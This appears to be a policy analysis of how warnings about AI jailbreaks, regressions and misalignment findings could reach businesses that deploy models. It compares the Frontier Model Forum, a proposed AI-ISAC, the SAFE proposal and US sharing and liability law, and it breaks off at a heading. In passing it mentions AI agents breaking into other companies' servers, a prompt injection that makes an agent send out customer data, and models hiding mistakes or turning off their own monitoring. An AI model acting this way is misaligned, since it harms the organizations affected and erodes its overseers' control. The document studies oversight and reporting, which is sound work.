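Alerts carry a Traffic Light Protocol label that shows how widely recipients may share them. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organization who need it to protect themselves |
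| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The difference between the two amber labels would matter a great deal to deployers. A provider that learned of a jailbreak under TLP:AMBER could warn the customers who need to act, but under TLP:AMBER+STRICT it could repair its own model without being allowed to tell customers why.

An early warning gives a company time, which helps only if the company has a defense to put in place. In September 2012, attackers were flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic. After Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase had trouble, FS-ISAC raised its threat level for the whole industry from "elevated" to "high." Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and PNC came under attack the following week. They had been able to prepare, but their websites still suffered disruptions.

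AI faults fit this system less well than malware does. A fingerprint identifies one exact file, but no fingerprint can cover every rewording of a jailbreak. Anonymity is also harder to preserve. A typical ISAC report is about an outside attacker, and it hardly matters which bank was targeted, but a jailbreak report is about a weakness in a company's product, and naming the model identifies the company. If the analysts remove the model's name, deployers can't tell whether the report applies to them.

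FS-ISAC's program for companies that banks depend on, which Google Cloud joined in 2022, would suit AI very well. A supplier in such a program can warn many of its customers through an organization that already knows whom to contact at each one.

### Why a member might keep quiet

Members of an exchange can free ride by using other members' reports while keeping their own findings to themselves. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyzes this problem. In its model, a firm on its own spends money on security until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of losses. When firms share what they learn, each benefits from the others' spending and so spends less itself. Its security may still improve, and it can reach its old level of security more cheaply. But each firm does best by taking the others' information and giving none. If they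 all do this, the exchange collapses and the industry spends too little on security, so the paper concludes that members need some incentive to contribute.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models firms that compete for the same customers and finds that sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. When one firm does more of either, its rival has reason to do more too. Sharing is also worth more to larger firms and in more competitive industries. This seems encouraging for AI, where a few large companies sell similar models, but the result depends on customers rewarding better security. Customers may do so after data breaches, which make the news, but a deployer can seldom tell which provider handles jailbreaks best.

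Both papers are theoretical, but an invented example shows what their disagreement could mean for AI. Suppose each of six providers finds one jailbreak a month that works on all their models. Sharing it costs the finder $30,000 in staff time and embarrassment, and saves each of the other five $20,000. If everyone shares, each provider gains 5 × $20,000 − $30,000 = $70,000 a month. A provider that keeps its own finding secret while the others share gains $100,000, as long as nobody notices.

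Now suppose the group expels any member it catches, the chance of getting caught is p each month, and a provider values each month's gain at 95% of the previous month's. Sharing is the better policy if

70,000 / (1 − 0.95) ≥ 100,000 / (1 − 0.95(1 − p)),

which is true when p is at least about 2.3%. Even a small risk of expulsion is therefore enough in this example. A provider that never contributed anything would soon attract attention. One that handed over its minor findings and kept the embarrassing ones might never get caught, and the others might hesitate to expel a company whose minor findings they value.

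Most deployers would rarely find anything to share, so an exchange that expects members to contribute as much as they receive has little reason to admit them. FS-ISAC's dues partly solve this problem for small banks, which can pay to receive warnings even if they have few discoveries of their own to share. An AI exchange could admit deployers on the same terms.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is the nearest thing model providers have to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Its member companies signed their agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, was not one of the six members in May 2026, so businesses that run Kimi might not learn of a jailbreak that the members discuss in private.

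Members share three categories of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The second is threats, including people who try to steal or manipulate models and the methods they use. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum says the first category includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality," which could in principle include missing minus signs. But the Forum's examples all involve attacks, and it says the agreement is for the most serious risks, so members probably don't use it for ordinary declines in quality.

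The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models, training them to be safer, planning for incidents and fixing a company's own systems. The list does not include warning customers, and deployers outside the Forum receive nothing directly. If Anthropic told OpenAI about a jailbreak, OpenAI could block it, protecting the businesses that use its API, but those businesses would not learn from the exchange that they had been exposed and so would have no reason to search their logs for earlier abuse.

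Keeping the group small makes sense because six companies are much less likely than 5,000 customers to leak a working jailbreak, and because the Forum can bring together the teams that build the defenses. Amazon and Microsoft also run cloud platforms, so they may be able to use what they learn to protect deployers of other companies' models. But the Forum itself warns that information can fail to reach the people who most need it if nobody has decided who should receive it, and deployers are in that position.

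The Forum reports that the first year's exchanges led to concrete improvements in its members' safety and security, and helped produce resources for dealing with misuse. It doesn't say how many reports members shared or give an example. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors. Both accounts could be true, since a confidential exchange leaves little for outsiders to find. But outsiders can't rule out that some members benefit from others' reports without sharing their own. The Forum could publish how many findings each member contributed in a year and how many led another member to change something, without describing the findings themselves.

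The Forum plans to admit other frontier companies, explore sharing with governments, and distribute safety tools more widely. The tools could reach ordinary deployers first, because a company can install a filter without knowing the secret finding that led to it.

### An AI-ISAC that has yet to open

The US government proposed a broader exchange in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called on the Department of Homeland Security to work with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Cyber Director to set up an AI-ISAC, which would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure.

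Progress on the AI-ISAC has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. Cybersecurity Dive adds that agencies were circulating a draft memo on how to set up the center and considering several options. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that companies would not feel they had to create a parallel group, but six months later they proposed one, called SAFE. By December 2026 there was still no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened.

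Turmoil at CISA may be part of the reason. An industry source told Axios (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026) that staff cuts and doubts about the agency's future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. This is one anonymous person's account, but an exchange cannot work if members do not know who will receive their reports.

Even if the AI-ISAC opens as planned, it would be more useful to some deployers than others. Hospitals and power companies would be obvious recipients because they are part of critical infrastructure, but a start-up that sells contract-review software might not qualify. The plan was also about security threats, so a decline in a model's ability to read tables would probably fall outside it.

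### The White House's coordination group and task force

Meanwhile, the White House has created two other bodies. The first followed a June 2026 executive order and brings AI developers together with companies that run essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that members will share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have found and try not to duplicate one another's work. The group includes developers of open-source models, but Sean Cairncross, the White House cyber director, did not say which developers had joined.

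The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the collaboration the tasks of coordinating scans for vulnerabilities, confirming that the vulnerabilities are real, and deciding which patches should come first. All three tasks concern flaws that AI models discover in other software. A hospital might learn through the group that its database is vulnerable, but it would not expect to hear about a new jailbreak for the model in its triage tool. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a separate task under the order, a voluntary framework for AI companies to disclose their models. Officials could learn more about the models through this framework, but it would not by itself give deployers any information.

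The second body, the "Super Intelligence Force," is a task force with a wider remit that President Trump announced on October 4. It is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA was absent from the announcement and, a month later, from public discussion of the task force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency.

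The experts have a good point, because CISA has worked with these operators for years and knows many of the people who would have to act on a warning. A new task force would have to build those relationships while dealing with its first emergencies. But after the cuts at CISA, adding it to the task force would not be enough. CISA would also need the staff to answer calls and the authority to coordinate with other agencies. The industry source told Axios that CISA employees no longer seemed to have that authority.

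The existing arrangements were built for cybersecurity, but Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, expects the next dangerous capability to be in biology, where companies and the government have no established way to share information. She proposes a permanent center where they would exchange information about threats, some of it classified. Her main evidence is the June dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos, a related Anthropic model, in which the government and Anthropic had no agreed set of facts and made up the rules as they went along.

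No one can know whether such a center would have prevented the export controls, but it might at least have given officials a place to check Amazon's finding with Anthropic before they acted. That would have helped the deployers who lost access to Fable 5, even though they would not have been members.

### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, is the only one of these AI bodies that would clearly admit ordinary deployers. It comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition that Nvidia launched on July 27, 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) published the draft for comment on August 4. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. Hugging Face had recently been the victim of the kind of incident the proposal covers.

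According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system gets into or exploits another organization's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no right to. Members would also report certain near misses. They would preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of what the agent did, and its permissions and credentials.

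According to the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would have to report an intrusion even if the system had appeared to be a simulation. This rule is sensible because the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into during tests needed to know, whatever anyone had intended. It also avoids the question of deception that complicates reporting under the American state laws.

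The proposal then sets out a series of steps. The 72-hour limit comes from a Cybersecurity Dive report on the draft.

| Time limit | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
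| 90 days | Report on repairs |

This order of notification is better than the one in most of the laws on AI incidents, because the affected organizations learn of an incident before the central body does. But the 72-hour step covers exposed data and does not cover wrong answers.

The deadlines would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case if they had started on July 20, when OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day. SAFE would have received a confidential report by July 24, and a preliminary public report would have been due by August 19. OpenAI's first two public statements might have counted as the preliminary report, although its full technical report came a week after that deadline.

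Reports of near misses could have helped more. If the warning signs of late May had counted as near misses, somebody outside OpenAI might have asked about them six weeks before the breach, though OpenAI would first have had to recognize that they were worth reporting.

SAFE would cover a jailbreak only in some circumstances. If someone used one to make an agent steal customer data, the theft would be reportable and the jailbreak would be part of the explanation. A researcher's demonstration that a jailbreak works would meet none of the three main triggers, though it might count as a near miss. The proposal would not normally cover a behavioral regression. Larkfield's missing minus signs involved no intrusion and exposed no data, so its customers would need another source of warning.

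### What SAFE borrows from aviation

The drafters took inspiration from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others in US aviation report mistakes to NASA in confidence. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an AI agent could serve as its flight recorder, because it has a view of everything the agent does. Aviation keeps these two systems separate. Flight recorders help official investigators explain accidents, while NASA's system collects people's own accounts of smaller problems and does not accept accident reports. SAFE would handle both kinds of information, and companies may be less frank about near misses if they must report them to the same place they send evidence of a serious intrusion.

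Keeping the evidence could also be difficult. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect existing contracts, which would include promises of zero data retention. The businesses with the most sensitive data might therefore have the least evidence to offer after an incident.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, raises a more basic objection in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once reported himself to NASA after flying into restricted airspace because of a garbled radio message. He was willing to because NASA neither punishes pilots nor competes with their employers. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since participating organizations would run it and governments could only observe. Accascina proposes keeping individual reports confidential but publishing the lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that expire after a set time.

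This is the right default for deployers, most of whom will never join. The Linux Foundation's outline allows for it, since SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for any business to use. But companies would have some influence over what SAFE publishes about their own failures, and they could easily claim that embarrassing details are a security risk. Accascina would therefore let a company correct errors and point out real dangers, but not make the final decision about what is published.

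A reader of his article, Justin Philip Flores, questioned whether the comparison works. Pilots get limited immunity in return for reporting, and he doubted that lawmakers would offer the same to AI companies. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place even if the pilot says nothing. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of its internal tests. Accascina conceded the point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which does not exist now. That record would be useful, but it would contain only what companies chose to report.

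### Companies outside the alliance

SAFE remains a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a request for comments in early September, and there appears to have been no public announcement since then that members have adopted it or begun sending reports.

The alliance grew from about two dozen organizations to more than 120 in its first week or so. Its members include Capital One and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined as of August. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were still absent when Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation on September 2. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company did not join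 because he was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons.

He objects to the alliance's support for open models, but that does not seem to be a reason to refuse to exchange incident reports. SAFE could separate the two issues by admitting companies outside the alliance. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But the companies whose models caused the July incidents have the most to disclose, so their absence matters more than the enthusiasm of a hundred others.

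Deployers could still benefit from an exchange that these providers didn't join. Ten businesses that build on the same OpenAI model might discover that their agents had all misused credentials in the same week, and could then restrict the agents' permissions. They could also give OpenAI their combined evidence, which would be harder to dismiss than one customer's complaint. They would still depend on OpenAI to find the cause and fix the model.

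### How a warning could reach an ordinary deployer

The table compares the bodies from the point of view of a business that builds a product on someone else's model.

| Body | Who can take part | What they share | Would an ordinary deployer hear of it? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Financial firms and some of their suppliers | Cyber threats and advice | Yes, if it is a member | Running since 1999 |
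| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI companies | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | No, except through better safeguards | Running since March 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided; intended for critical infrastructure | AI security threats | Perhaps, if it runs critical infrastructure | No sign that it has opened |
| US coordination group | AI developers and essential services | Software flaws that AI finds | Only about flaws in other software, and mainly if it runs essential services | Announced in July 2026 |
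| Super Intelligence Force | A government task force that works with companies and civil society | No published list | No stated route | Announced in October 2026 |
| SAFE | Developers, deployers, cloud companies, researchers and others | Intrusions, leaks and some near misses by AI agents | Yes, if it is a member or affected, or if SAFE publishes the lesson | Draft |

None of the AI bodies clearly covers an ordinary decline in the quality of a model's answers. Such faults are usually specific to one provider, which can warn its own customers without an exchange. An exchange is more useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. The Forum already collects those but has no published arrangement for passing them on.

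The Forum could warn deployers without admitting thousands of members. When a shared jailbreak threatened deployers, the Forum could write a short alert that gave the affected models, the dates and a precaution but left out the working prompt. FS-ISAC could send the alert to banks, and the health industry's ISAC could send it to hospitals. Both already have verified members and contacts, and each could add advice for its own industry. Cloud platforms could forward the alert to start-ups and other businesses that belong to no ISAC. The Forum's members would first have to allow the information they share to be used to warn customers.

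## Legal liability as a barrier to sharing

Before the Forum's members agree to turn each other's findings into customer warnings, their lawyers will want to know what could happen if a warning is used in court. A warning might prove that the company knew of a fault, cause it to lose legal privilege or lead to an antitrust complaint. It might also become public, prompt a regulator to act or reveal a customer's secrets. Some of these concerns are much better founded than others, and a company that stays silent also takes legal risks.

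### A report as proof of knowledge

Suppose a provider tells an exchange on March 1 that its model sometimes gives wrong medicine doses, and on March 20 a clinic's chatbot harms a patient. In a negligence suit, the patient has to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care. The March 1 report is strong evidence that the provider knew of the danger and had time to act. In a product-liability suit, the same report could help show that the model was defective or needed a warning.

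American courts have only begun to decide how product liability applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge also let her argue that Google was liable as a component supplier. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that reasoning.

This fear is the most realistic of the six, but sharing adds less to the legal risk than it might seem. The patient's lawyers can demand the provider's internal test results, support tickets and messages whether or not it shared anything. Federal evidence rules also stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. But they often don't protect the investigation that led to the repair, so a provider may worry more about writing down why it retrained its model than about retraining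 it.

An invented example shows when this worry could keep a provider quiet. Suppose a fault will injure 40 people if the provider says nothing and 10 if it warns its customers. A victim who sues wins 30% of the time without the warning as evidence and 45% of the time with it. If every victim sues, the provider loses 12 cases by staying silent (40 × 0.3) and 4.5 by giving the warning (10 × 0.45). But AI faults are hard to trace. If only one in five victims of the silent provider discovers that the model caused the injury, silence leads to 2.4 lost cases, fewer than the warning does. Telling a competitor is even less attractive, because it creates the same evidence without preventing any injuries among the provider's own customers.

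### Privilege, antitrust and public records

Legal privilege lets a company withhold certain communications with lawyers, and documents prepared for a lawsuit, from its opponent. The company can lose this protection by showing them to outsiders. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report on what had gone wrong. The court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit, and the bank had given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

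A provider can manage the risk of waiving legal privilege when it reports a failure, because privilege never protects the underlying facts. It can share the affected versions, the dates and the failure rate, and keep its lawyers' opinion about who is to blame in a separate document.

The fear of antitrust liability is less well founded. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement to reassure competitors that wanted to share cyber threat information. The agencies explained that such information is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans, and that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement does not bind private plaintiffs, but no exchange appears to have faced antitrust action merely for passing on threat data.

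The legal risk is greater when competitors agree on how to respond to a finding than when they only share it. Two providers can probably tell each other about a jailbreak without difficulty. If they also agreed to hold back their new models until both had fixed it, they would be limiting what customers can buy, and they would need legal advice first.

Public-records requests are a concern only if a government receives the information, so a provider that emails its customers does not face this problem. Federal law exempts confidential business information from disclosure, and the Supreme Court interpreted that exemption broadly in 2019. State laws differ, so a company may have more reason to worry about reporting to a state agency.

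### Regulators and customers' secrets

Companies have more reason to fear that regulators will use their candid statements against them. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds, relying partly on employees' internal messages about its security weaknesses. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, but by then the company had been defending itself for two years. The export controls on Fable 5 are a closer example, because the US government imposed them in response to a finding about a single jailbreak.

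Breach of confidentiality is also a realistic fear. A useful report about a jailbreak may include a customer's prompt, document or product name, and sharing it could break a contract or a privacy law. The provider can usually avoid this by using invented data, as the accounting firm did.

### Liability for staying silent

Many US courts recognize a duty to warn people about a danger the seller discovers after the sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of product-liability law, an influential summary published in 1998, sets out four conditions for this duty: (1) the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk to people or property; (2) it can identify those who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk; (3) it can reach them, and they can act on the warning; and (4) the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

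These conditions fit a provider with an API well, because it has its customers' addresses and the customers can switch to another version. The developer of an open-weight model could more easily argue that it does not know who uses the model. A provider that sells through a cloud platform might satisfy the duty by warning the platform, if it could reasonably expect the platform to pass the warning on.

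Not every state accepts this duty, however, and some courts may decide that access to a model is a service rather than a product. Negligence and product liability law also seldom compensates purely financial losses. The patient who got the wrong dose could sue under it, but the accounting firm with the missing minus signs would probably have to rely on its contract with the provider.

In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people will be able to sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A manufacturer will also be liable for a defect that it could have prevented with a safety update. The directive gives providers a reason to fix and announce dangerous faults, but deployers can't use it to recover their own losses because only individuals can claim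 under it.

Deliberate concealment can be a crime. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by hiding a data breach.

US lawmakers have proposed expanding liability further. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Such laws would increase the legal risk of making a damaging report, but also of letting a preventable hack go ahead.

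### What the 2015 law protects

Congress tried to reduce these fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). Under the Act, a company may share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or another company for a "cybersecurity purpose," so a provider's email to a deployer can qualify.

The US Code, as govinfo publishes it, defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify any of several things, including malicious reconnaissance, methods of defeating a security control, security vulnerabilities and the harm an incident has caused. A defensive measure is a technique, device or other step that detects, prevents or reduces a threat or vulnerability, such as a rule that blocks malicious files. A cybersecurity purpose means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a cybersecurity threat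 or security vulnerability.

The protections depend on who receives the information.

| Fear | Sharing with another company | Sharing with the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the act of sharing | Courts must dismiss it | Courts must dismiss it, if the company used an approved channel |
| An antitrust claim | Exempt | Rarely arises |
| Loss of privilege or trade-secret protection | No promise | Sharing does not waive either |
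| A public-records request | Does not arise | Exempt under federal and state law |
| Use by regulators | No promise | No enforcement against lawful activities, but agencies may draw on it for cybersecurity rules |
| Use as evidence that the company knew of a fault | No protection | No protection for the company's own copy |

The last row is the most important. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for monitoring its systems or sharing indicators in line with CISA 2015. This protects the company from a claim that it was wrong to share, but it barely addresses the best-founded fear. If the clinic's patient sues over the wrong dose, the Act gives the provider no defense, and the patient's lawyers can still ask for the report.

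The bar on regulators using shared information could matter in a case like Fable 5, but it is unclear whether Amazon shared its finding under the Act. A court would also have to decide whether an export control counts as regulating a company's lawful activities.

According to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1507*, the Act also does not excuse price-fixing, force anyone to share, make a company liable for choosing not to, or change contracts. A customer whose prompt appeared in a shared report could therefore argue that it can still sue for breach of a confidentiality clause. The provider would reply that the Act bars suits over sharing and has no exception for contracts. Until a court settles this, a cautious provider will remove the customer's data. The Act already requires companies to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

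### Four kinds of news tested against the definitions

Congress wrote these definitions with hackers in mind. They fit some news about AI models well and other news hardly at all.

| News | Example | Do the definitions cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Someone uses a deployer's stolen access key to read its customers' files | Yes |
| Jailbreak | Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send customer data to an attacker | Very probably |
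| Jailbreak | A user talks a chatbot into giving forbidden advice | Disputable |
| Behavioral regression | A model starts dropping minus signs | No |
| Misalignment finding | An agent under test breaks into another company's server | Probably |
| Misalignment finding | A model sometimes conceals its mistakes | Probably not |

Jailbreaks are the hardest to classify, because the Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison protects the public rather than the system, so it may not qualify. A provider could argue that a jailbreak damages the system's integrity by making it do what its owner has forbidden. The Act also excludes any action that only violates a consumer's terms of service, which may cover someone tricking a chatbot on their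 own account. The provider has a stronger argument if the jailbreak produces help with hacking, since that could lead to an attack on another system.

No court appears to have ruled on any of this, and people who work with the law disagree about how much it needs to change. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI and that some observers consider broader definitions vital. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that he would still add new ones for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy of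 it.

The missing minus signs are easier to classify, because nobody is trying to harm a system and the fault does not help anyone who might try. A regression would count only if it weakened security, for example by making an agent easier to hijack.

Whether the Act covers a case of misalignment depends largely on whether the model did something to a computer system. The Act describes a threat as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system, and does not require a human attacker. The intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face seems to fit this description, even if the agents had no malicious intent, because only some items on the list of indicators use the word "malicious." The items about vulnerabilities and methods of defeating security controls do not. For the same reason, the Act might cover a model that turns off its own monitoring. A model that hides a mistake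 in a spreadsheet has not attacked anything, so the Act probably does not protect a provider that shares this finding.

### Lapses and a stalemate in the Senate

Even in the clear cases, the future of the Act's protections has been uncertain since 2025. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 30, 2025. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that Congress revived the protections six weeks later, on November 12, and that they lapsed again from the end of January 30, 2026, until February 3. Another extension ran through September. A short-term budget measure then moved the expiry date to December 11, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

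The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) notes that the Act continues to apply to actions it authorized, and information companies obtained under it, before its expiry date. But a company that discovers a new threat after that date has to decide whether to share information about it without the Act's protection.

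A long renewal has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. He wants Congress to add a ban on federal officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. One makes no other changes, and the other would also have protected companies retroactively for sharing during the first lapse.

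Supporters have tried to bypass the committee by adding the renewal to the annual defense bill. The House passed its version in July with an extension through 2035, while the Senate's version failed a procedural vote. In November, major business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the final bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities were among the industries involved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

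As of December 5, six days before the protections end, there was no public sign that Congress had agreed on another extension. Paul will lose the chair in January because Democrats won the Senate in November. That could end the stalemate, but Peters is retiring, so someone else will have to take up his bills.

### Did sharing fall during the lapses?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the lapses affected sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more. He is well placed to notice a sharp drop among his own members, but he is less likely to hear from companies that never joined. The industry groups wrote in November that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. They may be right, but they were lobbying for the renewal,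 and the part of their letter that Bureaucracy Times quotes gives no figures for the lapses.

The best long-running figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA, an agency in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created in 2016. Participants connect their security software to AIS to exchange indicators in a machine-readable form. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the yearly totals.

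| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The Act's protections were in force throughout these years, so they cannot explain the swings. The 2022 collapse happened mostly because one federal participant, which had shared about 9 million items, stopped sharing. The Record reports that the reason was unspecified security concerns. The 2024 recovery came mostly from one cybersecurity platform, which joined in March and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections. Without it, the 2024 total would have been less than 2.3 million.

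Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, and the inspector general blamed the agency for doing too little to recruit members. The office asked 135 participants for their views and heard from only ten, all private organizations. Those it interviewed found the service useful, but participants who had lost interest were probably the least likely to reply.

These figures are good evidence that legal protection alone is not enough to keep companies sharing, though participation might have been even lower without it. The figures also leave out sharing through ISACs and private groups, and in them a million outdated addresses count a million times as much as one early description of a new attack.

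### Does protection increase sharing?

Official reviews are more favorable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that policies and actions under the Act had helped sharing between the government and others. It noted that outside organizations had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act. But the Congressional Research Service explains that Homeland Security was already creating AIS under other powers. The service might have appeared without the liability protection, so its early growth does not show that the protection worked.

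The inspectors general of seven agencies also found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, though the one large platform joined AIS during that period. An earlier review, as summarized on Mondaq, identified problems that have little to do with lawsuits. Agencies could not easily move information out of classified systems, and the most significant barriers concerned AIS, which put everything into a single feed.

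The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that the Act's liability and antitrust protections gave companies the legal confidence to share (CNAS, 2026). This is plausible, and companies' requests for renewal suggest that they value the protections. But a company may want legal cover for sharing it would do anyway. A better test would compare how much similar companies share with and without protection. The six-week lapse was a chance to make this comparison, but the agency would have had to publish weekly figures for each type of participant. In a combined total, a change by one large contributor could hide what everyone else was doing.

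GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, drew on a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and academia. Several named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and better threat sharing is one of the report's 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts saw uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to voluntarily share information about AI tools. The report also says the Act's age makes AI-specific threats difficult to report.

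This is the most direct evidence that liability discourages sharing information about AI, but it is expert opinion, and GAO did not count the reports companies withheld. The experts were also discussing cybersecurity, so they may have been thinking more of stolen credentials and hijacked agents than of wrong answers. Competition could explain much of the failure to share equally well, since a provider that reveals an embarrassing fault may lose customers even if nobody sues.

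### How pilots and hospitals are protected

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gives individuals a reason to report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried a similar scheme in 1975, but pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA began collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way.

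The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it does not help someone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record, and an injured passenger can still sue the airline. This would be a good model for protecting an AI engineer who wants to report a near miss, but it would do little for a company worried about lawsuits from its customers.

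US patient-safety organizations come closer to what AI companies need. Under a 2005 law, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to one of these organizations, which compares it with reports from other hospitals. The analysis is then privileged, so an injured patient generally cannot obtain it for a lawsuit. Unlike CISA 2015, this law addresses the reporting organization's fear of creating evidence against itself.

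The patient can still get the medical record and question the staff, because the privilege does not cover original records. It also does not cover reports that other laws require. Hospitals in Kentucky and Florida argued that certain incident reports were privileged because the hospitals had put them in their patient-safety systems. Both states' supreme courts disagreed, since state law required the hospitals to create those reports. An AI privilege would raise the same question whenever a provider shared a finding that it also had to report under California's SB 53 or a similar law.

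### Would immunity let companies off too easily?

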